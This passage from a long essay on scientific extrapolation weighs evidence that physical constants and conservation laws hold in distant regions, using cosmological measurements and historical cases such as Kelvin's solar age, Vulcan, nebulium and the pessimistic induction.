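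The ytterbium limit implies that $\alpha$ has changed by less than a few parts in a billion over the age of the universe only if the rate of change has been steady. Murphy and colleagues argue that nobody knows how a constant would vary if it did, so assuming a steady rate is as much a guess as assuming no change at all. For example, a field might have changed for a billion years and then settled down.

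### The first minutes and the first light

Two kinds of evidence go back further than any galaxy. Nuclear reactions in the first few minutes after the Big Bang set the proportions of hydrogen, deuterium and helium. These proportions therefore depend on $\alpha$, several masses and the strength of gravity, which controlled how fast the universe was expanding. *Metastable Cosmological Constant and Gravitational Bubbles* (2025) quotes an analysis in which gravity at that time was at most 10% weaker or 13% stronger than now. On Dirac's hypothesis, it would have been stronger by a factor of about $10^{15}$. The cosmic background radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when electrons and nuclei first combined into atoms. The timing depended on $\alpha$ and the mass of the electron. Assuming the standard model, the pattern in the radiation shows that neither differed from its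 present value by more than about 1%.

| Test | How long ago, in years | What it limits | Size of change still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ytterbium clocks | Now | $\alpha$ | A few parts in $10^{19}$ per year |
| Oklo reactor | 2 billion | $\alpha$ and nuclear constants together | About 1 part in 10 million |
| CH and water lines | 7 billion | $\alpha$ | 0.55 parts per million |
| Methanol lines | 7 billion | Proton-to-electron mass ratio | About 0.5 parts per million |
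| Quasar absorption | 6 to 11 billion | $\alpha$ | About 1 part per million |
| Oxygen lines seen by Webb telescope | 11 to 13.2 billion | $\alpha$ | About 1 part in 10,000 |
| Background radiation | 13.8 billion | $\alpha$ and electron mass | About 1 part in 100 |
| Light elements | 13.8 billion | Gravity | About 1 part in 10 |

The limits are much weaker for earlier times, so unknown mechanisms could have operated in the early universe. *Energy injection versus scaling symmetry as solutions to the Hubble tension* describes one such mechanism. Two ways of measuring the present expansion rate disagree by nearly 10%, and the disagreement would shrink if $\alpha$ had been 1.24% larger and the electron 2.44% lighter when the first atoms formed. Shifts that large are allowed only if there is also a hidden set of particles that mirrors the known ones. In the main version of the model, the field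 that causes the shifts then dies away so fast that by redshift 7.1 its effect on $\alpha$ is 2 parts in 10 trillion, hundreds of millions of times too small to detect in quasar spectra.

The only evidence for this field is the disagreement it is meant to explain. If it exists, every atom in the universe was once slightly different, but no galaxy's spectrum would show the difference. Claims about what happens in a remote galaxy today are safer than claims about that earlier time, because the field would have faded there too by now.

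### Whether the contents are the same everywhere

Whether distant regions contain the same things is a separate question from whether they have the same laws and constants. The most precise evidence on it is again the background radiation, which is about one part in 800 warmer than average in one direction and cooler by the same amount in the opposite one. The usual explanation is that the Solar System is moving at about 370 kilometres per second, which shifts the radiation ahead of us to shorter wavelengths. After cosmologists subtract this effect, the remaining differences are about one part in 100,000.

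In 1984, George Ellis and John Baldwin proposed checking the explanation by counting distant sources. The same motion should make sources ahead of us look slightly brighter and closer together, so a survey with a fixed brightness limit should count more of them in that direction. In 2021, Nathan Secrest and colleagues applied the test to 1.36 million quasars. They expected an excess of about 0.7% and found about 1.5%, in roughly the predicted direction. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in a million. In 2025, Lukas Böhme and colleagues reported an excess nearly four times the expected one in surveys of radio galaxies.

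Nobody knows why the counts disagree with the radiation. The surveys might be slightly more sensitive in some parts of the sky than in others, which could easily produce a false difference of 1%. If the excess is real, matter on the largest scales we can see is either lopsided or moving relative to the radiation, and the cosmological principle fails within the observable universe. That would only slightly weaken claims about the contents of a galaxy 100 billion light years away, since an excess of 1.5% hardly changes the chance that the galaxy contains hydrogen. It would not affect the claim about the machine.

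Astronomers have also looked for signs that space repeats. The background radiation reaches us from a sphere about 45 billion light years in radius. If space repeats over a distance shorter than the sphere's diameter, the sphere intersects a copy of itself in a circle. We would see that circle twice, in different directions, with the same sequence of warm and cool spots. Searches of data from the WMAP and Planck satellites have found no matching circles. For most shapes of space, any straight path from the Earth back to itself must therefore be at least 98.5% as long as the sphere's diameter, or about 89 billion light years. Shorter loops might still exist elsewhere, because in some spaces the length of a loop depends on where it starts.

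We may therefore be able to see the galaxy at 100 billion light years. If space repeats every 95 billion light years in its direction, the same galaxy is also 5 billion light years away in that direction.

Space could also be finite because it curves back on itself, like the surface of a sphere. In the standard equations, which Ellis sets out, curvature depends on $\Omega_0$, the total density of the universe divided by the density that makes space exactly flat. If $\Omega_0$ is above 1, space is finite with a radius of curvature

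$$R = \frac{c}{H_0\sqrt{\Omega_0 - 1}},$$

where $H_0$ is the present expansion rate and $c/H_0$ is about 14.4 billion light years. Data from Planck and galaxy surveys allow $\Omega_0$ to be at most about 1.003. The radius is then at least 260 billion light years, and a traveller in a straight line would have to cover over 1,600 billion to get home. Better data could raise that minimum, but if $\Omega_0$ is exactly 1, no measurement will ever show it, because every measurement has some error. This is the practical side of the problem with duplicate Earths, which need space to be infinite or at least unimaginably large.

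### Dark matter and dark energy

The argument from humility has its best examples in cosmology. Stars at the edges of galaxies orbit too fast for the visible matter to hold them, and the background radiation has the pattern expected if there were about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Nobody knows what dark matter is. Dark energy, which makes up about two thirds of the universe's total mass and energy, is even less well understood. So physicists have not identified about 95% of what the universe contains.

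Neither dark matter nor dark energy makes any noticeable difference in a laboratory. By the usual estimate of dark matter's density near the Sun, the whole Earth contains only about 600 grams of it at any time. The dark energy in the same volume is equivalent to about 6 milligrams of mass. They dominate the universe because they are also present in the vast spaces between stars and galaxies, where there is almost nothing else.

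The evidence for dark matter might also turn out to reflect a mistaken law of gravity. Some physicists think that gravity departs from Newton's and Einstein's theories where it is extremely weak, as in the outskirts of galaxies. That idea predicts the rotation speeds of many galaxies well but has trouble with clusters of galaxies and the background radiation, so most cosmologists prefer an unseen kind of matter. If the minority are right, a law that physicists extended from the Solar System to galaxies is wrong there, which is the sort of failure that defenders of humility have in mind. Even so, the law would be wrong about how strongly gravity pulls, and the proposed replacements generally keep energy conservation.

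The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has given the strongest hint that dark energy changes over time. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million light years apart, in today's distances, than a little more or less. Cosmologists can work out how the universe has expanded by measuring how large that separation looks at different redshifts. DESI's second set of results, from 2025, covers more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the background radiation, it favours changing dark energy over a constant density by 3.1 standard errors, while physicists usually want 5 before they announce a discovery. Adding observations of exploding stars gives between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue, though recalibrating the catalogue that gave 4.2 has since reduced that figure to 3.2.

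If dark energy does change, it is probably a field. Muller and colleagues note that such a field could interact with charged particles and make $\alpha$ vary as it evolves, which is what the clock and quasar measurements test for. None of the tests so far has found any variation, which is good evidence that the field, if it exists, has hardly any effect on atoms.

### Comparing regions that have never been in contact

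All these measurements are of places inside the observable universe, while the claim about the remote galaxy is about a place outside it. Astronomers can narrow this gap by comparing distant places with each other as well as with the Earth. Many of the galaxies that Jiang and colleagues used are in two patches of sky about 135 degrees apart. A galaxy at redshift 6 is now about 27 billion light years from us, so two such galaxies, one in each patch, are about 50 billion light years from each other. The radius of the observable universe is 46.4 billion light years, so each galaxy is outside the other's observable universe. Jiang and colleagues compared galaxies in four directions and found that $\alpha$ was the same in all of them to about 2 parts in 10,000.

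The background radiation lets us compare regions that are farther apart. The gas that emitted it on one side of our sky is now some 90 billion light years from the gas on the other side, nearly as far as the remote galaxy is from us. Yet the radiation has the same temperature on both sides, apart from the effect of our own motion. For an observer on one side, the other side is beyond every horizon, but our evidence shows that they would be right to expect the same temperature there. We have no reason to think that such extrapolations start to fail when made from our position.

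This is still induction, and how far it can go depends on how a constant might vary. If $\alpha$ changed steadily with position at the highest rates the two ALMA clouds allow, it would differ by about 6 parts per million at 100 billion light years in the first direction and by about 18 in the second. Either change is far too small to affect chemistry. But the change might not be steady. Uzan's review also covers models in which a wall separates regions with different constants, and measurements on our side of such a wall would not reveal it. As in the earlier example of a law with an unknown boundary, the answer depends partly on how likely one thought a boundary was before taking the measurements.

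The extrapolation is safer for some claims than for others. A region with a different $\alpha$ might have different chemistry and perhaps no life, but if a field sets the value of $\alpha$, energy is still conserved on both sides of the wall and inside it. The machine would require something stranger, in which the equations themselves change with time and no field accounts for the difference in energy. No measurement can exclude that beyond the horizon. Within the horizon, astronomers have compared atoms across more than 13 billion years and found no confirmed case of the equations changing.

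## Past extrapolations that failed and that held

Earlier physicists also extended their theories to things they could not examine, and some were badly wrong because of a mechanism nobody had discovered. These cases are much of what makes the argument from humility persuasive, though in several of them the law they relied on held up and something else was wrong.

### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

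In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun had been shining. The law of energy conservation, then fairly new, implied that the Sun was drawing on a limited store of energy. Physicists used Claude Pouillet's 1838 measurement of the strength of sunlight to calculate that a Sun with the heat capacity of water would cool by more than 1 °C a year if nothing replaced the heat.

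Physicists identified the Sun's energy store by ruling out alternatives, as James recounts in *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862*. Robert Mayer showed that no chemical fuel could have lasted even 5,000 years. Kelvin at first favoured the theory that meteors falling steadily into the Sun heated it. According to Kragh (2016), in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*, this would have needed 100 Earth masses of meteors every 4,750 years. So much matter close to the Sun should have disturbed Mercury's orbit and slowed passing comets, but astronomers saw too little sign of either. Kelvin then adopted a version of Hermann von Helmholtz's theory that the Sun's heat comes from its contraction, which turns gravitational energy into heat.

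When a cloud of mass $M$ gathers from a great distance into a uniform ball of radius $R$, it releases

$$E = \frac{3}{5}\,\frac{GM^2}{R}.$$

With modern figures for the Sun, that is about $2.3 \times 10^{41}$ joules. The Sun radiates $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules a second, so the supply would last about 19 million years. Helmholtz's figures implied about 23 million. Kragh points out that half of the energy would have stayed in the Sun as heat, and neither estimate includes this correction. But a Sun with a dense centre would have released more energy than a uniform one.

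Kelvin's own estimates ranged from 10 million years' supply of solar heat at the present rate to 50 or 100 million. In the essay, reprinted in his *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, he called it "most probable" that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 100 million years and "almost certain" that it had done so for less than 500 million. He added that the Sun could not keep people warm for many millions of years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us". He applied this exception only to his forecast, although an unknown source of energy would also undermine his estimate of the Sun's age.

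Over the next 25 years Kelvin became more confident. In 1887, using a new measurement of sunlight that later proved much too high, he calculated that the Sun's radius was shrinking by 35 metres a year. He concluded that the Sun had shone for no more than 20 million years and had 5 or 6 million left. Most geologists thought the Earth was at least 100 million years old, and Charles Darwin had estimated that the erosion of the Weald in southern England alone took 300 million years.

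The geologist James Croll objected in 1878 that other sources of energy might exist even if physicists could not think of any. His own suggestion, a collision between two bodies at hundreds of miles a second, was wrong too. In 1899 another geologist, Thomas Chamberlin, came much closer when he speculated that atoms might contain enormous energy and that conditions at the Sun's centre might release some of it.

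In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that a gram of radium, with its decay products, gives off about 100 calories an hour. Ernest Rutherford calculated that 2.5 parts per million of radium would account for the Sun's whole output. Kelvin replied in 1906 that it was "almost infinitely improbable" that radium added much to the Sun's heat. He was right about radium, which decays too quickly and has never shown up in the Sun's spectrum, but wrong to conclude that gravitational contraction was enough to power the Sun. By 1920 Arthur Eddington called the contraction theory "an unburied corpse", and in 1939 Hans Bethe worked out the nuclear reactions. Fusion turns about 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy. If a tenth of the Sun takes part, the Sun has fuel for roughly 10 billion years. AIP's *Kelvin, Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth* gives the accepted age of the Earth as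 4.5 billion years, nine times the limit Kelvin thought almost certain.

Energy conservation held, because fusion obeys it. The contraction calculation is still correct for bodies without a nuclear source, and astronomers use it for young stars that have not started fusion and for Jupiter, which shrinks by about a millimetre a year. Kelvin's mistake was to assume that the Sun had no other source of energy, when he had ruled out only the sources people had thought of. If he had allowed a 10% chance of an unknown source, and a 50% chance that such a source had kept the Sun going for over 500 million years, he would have had to allow a 5% chance that the Sun was that old, which would have made "almost certain" too strong.

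The claim that there is no perpetual motion machine in the remote galaxy doesn't require knowing every energy source, because a machine that draws on an undiscovered source is not creating energy. Someone who said that no life there could survive far from a star, for lack of energy, would be assuming, as Kelvin did, that we know every energy source.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1820s astronomers knew that Uranus was deviating slightly from the path calculated using Newton's theory. Either something unseen was pulling on it or the law of gravity was slightly wrong that far from the Sun. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently assumed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position, on the night he received Le Verrier's letter.

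In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving round slightly faster than it should, by 43 arcseconds per century on modern figures (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). According to James, Le Verrier considered a heavier Venus, which would have had the right effect on Mercury but the wrong one on the Earth. A planet as big as Mercury, at half its distance from the Sun, would also have explained the motion, but somebody should already have seen it. Le Verrier therefore proposed a swarm of small bodies. After an amateur astronomer reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier announced a planet, which he named Vulcan. Kelvin also thought the case was like Neptune's.

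Astronomers searched for decades and never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra motion without any new matter. Per orbit, it comes to

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a\,(1-e^2)},$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ is half the length of the orbit's long axis and $e$ measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives 43 arcseconds per century. For Uranus it gives about 0.002, far too little for anyone at the time to notice. Newton's law was inaccurate for both planets, but Le Verrier's method worked for Uranus because the inaccuracy there was negligible.

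Nobody could have known this in 1859, and after Neptune an unseen planet was a sensible guess. Astronomers have followed the same reasoning in other cases, several of which Bridgman (2007) collects in *The Cosmos in Your Pocket*:

| Anomaly | What astronomers suspected | What explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranus off its path | An unseen planet | Neptune, found in 1846 |
| Sirius moving unevenly | An unseen companion | A faint star, found in 1862 |
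| Procyon moving unevenly | An unseen companion | A faint star, found in 1896 |
| Mercury's orbit turning too fast | An unseen planet or swarm | General relativity, 1915 |
| Small errors left in Uranus's path | A planet beyond Neptune | A wrong figure for Neptune's mass |

Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930 while looking for a planet thought to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but Pluto is far too light to have caused them. An anomaly may reveal new matter, a wrong law or a wrong measurement, and it often takes later evidence to tell which. Astronomers face the same question with dark matter.

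Even where Newton's law failed, the error was small. Mercury's orbit turns a tenth of an arcsecond more per revolution than the law predicts, which is about 8 parts in 100 million of a full circle. A prediction that needed only rough accuracy would have been safe.

### New elements in the sky

Other apparently new substances turned out to be familiar matter. In 1864 William Huggins pointed a spectroscope at planetary nebulae, which are glowing clouds of gas, and saw bright green lines at 500.7 and 495.9 nanometres. The lines didn't match those of any known element, and in 1898 Margaret Huggins proposed calling their source "nebulium". According to Bridgman, the physicist John Nicholson calculated an atomic weight of 1.31 for it.

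By the 1920s chemists had filled the gaps among the light elements in the periodic table, which left no place for nebulium. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell suggested that the nebular lines attributed to it came from "atoms of known kinds shining under unfamiliar conditions". In 1927 Ira Bowen identified the unfamiliar condition as very low density. Some excited states of oxygen and nitrogen last far longer than usual before they emit light, roughly half a minute for the state behind the green lines. In ordinary laboratory gas, another atom collides with the excited one long before then and takes away its energy. A nebula is so thin that the atom usually emits its light before a collision. According to *The dark secrets of gaseous nebulae* (2010), Bowen identified eight of the strongest nebular lines. In 1931 experimenters reproduced two other nebular lines in a tube of thin gas, with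 a two-hour exposure.

The green lines, once thought to be a sign of new matter, come from oxygen that has lost two electrons. Jiang and colleagues measured the same pair of lines with the James Webb telescope to test whether the fine-structure constant varies.

During an eclipse in 1868, Pierre Janssen saw a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that did not belong to sodium. Norman Lockyer also studied the line and attributed it to a new element, helium. The Science Museum's *150 years since the discovery of helium* reports that others doubted and even mocked the idea, and that Lockyer's collaborator, Edward Frankland, publicly disowned it. In 1895 William Ramsay obtained helium from a uranium mineral.

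A year after the helium line, Charles Young and William Harkness saw an unidentified green line in the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere. Astronomers attributed it to another new element, "coronium". As *The 2023 Australian Total Solar Eclipse* (2025) recounts, Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén eventually traced the line to iron that has lost 13 electrons. Singh, Ramesh and Muthu Priyal (2026), in *Coronal spectroscopy*, explain that this put the corona's temperature at about a million degrees, far hotter than the Sun's visible surface. The same laws applied to iron there as anywhere else, but astronomers had been badly wrong about the conditions.

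Lines in the star Zeta Puppis misled people in another way. The lines of hydrogen follow the formula

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{2^2}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right), \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, \dots$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $R$ is a constant. In 1896 Edward Pickering found that the star's lines fitted only if $n$ was 2.5, 3.5 and so on, and he decided that they came from hydrogen in some unusual state. Niels Bohr's model of the atom gave a better answer in 1913. Helium with a single electron has lines at

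$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = 4R\left(\frac{1}{4^2}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right) = R\left(\frac{1}{2^2}-\frac{1}{(n/2)^2}\right),$$

so odd values of $n$ produce the halves.

Before 1895, nobody could have told from the evidence that helium was a new element and coronium was not. Bridgman counts helium as the only new element proposed in this period of astronomy that turned out to be real. Nineteenth-century physics was incomplete, since Bowen and Bohr needed quantum theory, which did not exist when Huggins saw the green lines. But the better laws that physicists later found, mostly by studying atoms on Earth, also explained the nebulae and the stars.

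### How often stated errors were too small

Measurements of physical constants give a more systematic record, because physicists publish a margin of error with each result and later experiments can check it. Henrion and Fischhoff (2012) checked past measurements and recommended values in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986. They defined a surprise index, the share of newer results that differ from the older one by more than 2.3 of the older result's standard errors. The index should be about 2% if the older margins are right, the errors follow a bell curve, and the newer results are much more accurate. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

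In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with a margin of error of 4. In 1941, after further experiments, he lowered it to 299,776, with the same margin. The true value is 299,792.458, so his first recommendation was within its margin and his second was off by about four times its margin. Several experiments in the 1930s had agreed on a figure that was too low, possibly because people stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they expect.

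The surprise index is quite sensitive to understated errors. If the real errors are typically one and a half times as large as the stated ones, the index rises from 2% to about 12%, and if they are twice as large, it rises to 25%. People do worse with informal estimates. In experiments where they gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer, 20 to 45% of the answers fell outside.

Physicists adopted the threshold of five standard errors for a discovery because so many weaker results had failed to replicate. Hatfield (2022) notes in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* that researchers usually want independent confirmation even when the data seem to exclude a model with great confidence, since they may have missed a systematic error.

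This record is a good reason to distrust a claim that depends on the last digit of a measurement. It is weaker evidence about laws, as are the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected. Birge's 1941 figure for the speed of light was wrong by about 1 part in 18,000, but nobody had to give up the idea that light has a fixed speed. An error of that size in a measured constant would not affect the claim about the machine.

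### The pessimistic induction

Some philosophers draw a much more general conclusion from past mistakes. Larry Laudan's 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light is a wave in an ether that fills space. Augustin Fresnel's version of the wave theory implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round object's shadow. This seemed absurd, but experimenters found the spot. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, despite this successful prediction.

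The pessimistic induction is roughly the argument that our present theories are probably false because many successful past theories were false. On this argument, success is poor evidence that a theory is true, and success is the main evidence for our present theories. The conclusion is close to the catch-all hypothesis.

Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly overlooked serious alternatives to their theories, and that we should expect our own generation to be doing so. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, which is a sound method only if the true theory is among the theories they have considered. Stanford's main evidence comes from the study of heredity. Darwin supposed that each part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. He does not seem to have considered that parents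 and children might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, although his evidence fitted that idea equally well.

Kelvin also argued by elimination. The contraction theory was the only adequate one he knew of, so he called it, in a passage that James quotes, "the only theory consistent with natural laws which is adequate".

One reply to Stanford is that many more scientists are now looking for alternatives than in Darwin's day. Stanford answers that modern science may be more conservative, because researchers have to persuade their peers to fund them. Both points are plausible, and it's hard to say which matters more.

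### What survived

The best-known reply to Laudan is that scientists often keep much of a theory they reject. Fresnel's equations for how much light a glass surface reflects also follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, even though Fresnel derived them by assuming an ether that does not exist. The philosopher John Worrall used this example in 1989 to argue that we should trust the mathematical structure of successful theories more than their account of what the world is made of. Scientists likewise keep Newton's theory as an approximation to Einstein's.

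Critics reasonably object that it is easy to pick out the parts that deserved to survive once we know which ones did. The reply is useful only if someone can identify those parts in advance. Kelvin's case suggests doing this by checking which assumptions had been tested. Laboratory experiments had tested energy conservation directly, but none had tested whether the Sun had other sources of energy. A careful critic could have drawn that distinction in 1862, and Croll more or less did so in 1878.

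Failures have also tended to come in conditions that nobody had tested. Newton's theory was noticeably wrong for Mercury, the planet where the Sun's gravity is strongest. Kelvin was reasoning about the centre of the Sun, where the temperature is about 15 million degrees. Physicists used to believe that the laws of nature were the same for any process and its mirror image. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that no experiment had checked this for the weak nuclear force, which causes beta decay. Within months, Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues did the experiment and found that the weak force violates this symmetry. Every test of electromagnetism and the strong force, before and since, has found that they obey it. An effective field theory, unlike these older beliefs, gives some idea of the energy at which it should fail.

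Neither distance nor location caused any of these failures, which is some reason not to count a galaxy 100 billion light years away as an untested condition just because it is far away. Mercury and the Sun's core are both much closer to us than Uranus, where Newton's theory worked well. Physicists have extended laws from the laboratory to the planets, the stars and distant galaxies, and the confirmed failures have come from strong gravity, high energies or an untested force. Dark matter could be an exception if it turns out to be a failure of the law of gravity, but the cause would then be weak gravity, which also exists in our own galaxy. However, none of these cases comes from beyond a horizon.

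Energy conservation has survived a serious challenge. In the 1920s, experiments showed that electrons from beta decay come out with a range of energies, usually less than the nucleus has lost. Bohr suggested that energy might be conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle was carrying off the rest, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it. The particle, now called the neutrino, was the kind of new mechanism that defenders of humility expect, and it accounted for the missing energy without any change to the conservation law.

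### Why a list of cases gives no failure rate

The five anomalies in the table are a poor basis for estimating how often an anomaly means that a law is wrong. One of the five, or 20%, revealed a wrong law, but people remember these five because they are interesting. A complete count would include every small discrepancy that an astronomer traced to a faulty clock or an arithmetic mistake, and most of those were never written about in books.

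A list of failures does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out the total number of claims. Ten mistakes would be alarming if scientists had made only 20 equally confident claims, but reassuring if they had made 10,000. The total also depends on how one counts. Newton's theory could count as a single failure, or as millions of successful predictions and a few unsuccessful ones.

The philosopher Peter Lewis raised another objection to the pessimistic induction in 2001. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 theories in some past century were true, that every true theory was successful, and that 5% of the false ones were successful by luck. A historian would then find 20 successful theories that were true and 49 that were false, so about 70% of the successful theories would have been false. Now suppose that 500 of today's 1,000 theories are true. With the same 5% rate of luck, 500 successful theories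 would be true and 25 false, so about 95% would be true. Lewis argued that the historical record is therefore compatible with most of today's successful theories being true. It doesn't show that they are, since nobody knows how many of today's theories are true.

A fair estimate of the failure rate would require choosing the claims before looking at how they turned out. Henrion and Fischhoff came fairly close to this by taking whole series of measurements, so their results are better evidence than any collection of anecdotes. One could try the same with every conservation law in a physics textbook from 1900. Conservation of energy, momentum and electric charge would pass, but conservation of mass would fail, because the Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of mass into light every second. That is one failure in four, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate. It also isn't clear that mass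 should count as a failure, since physicists now treat it as a form of energy, and total energy is still conserved.
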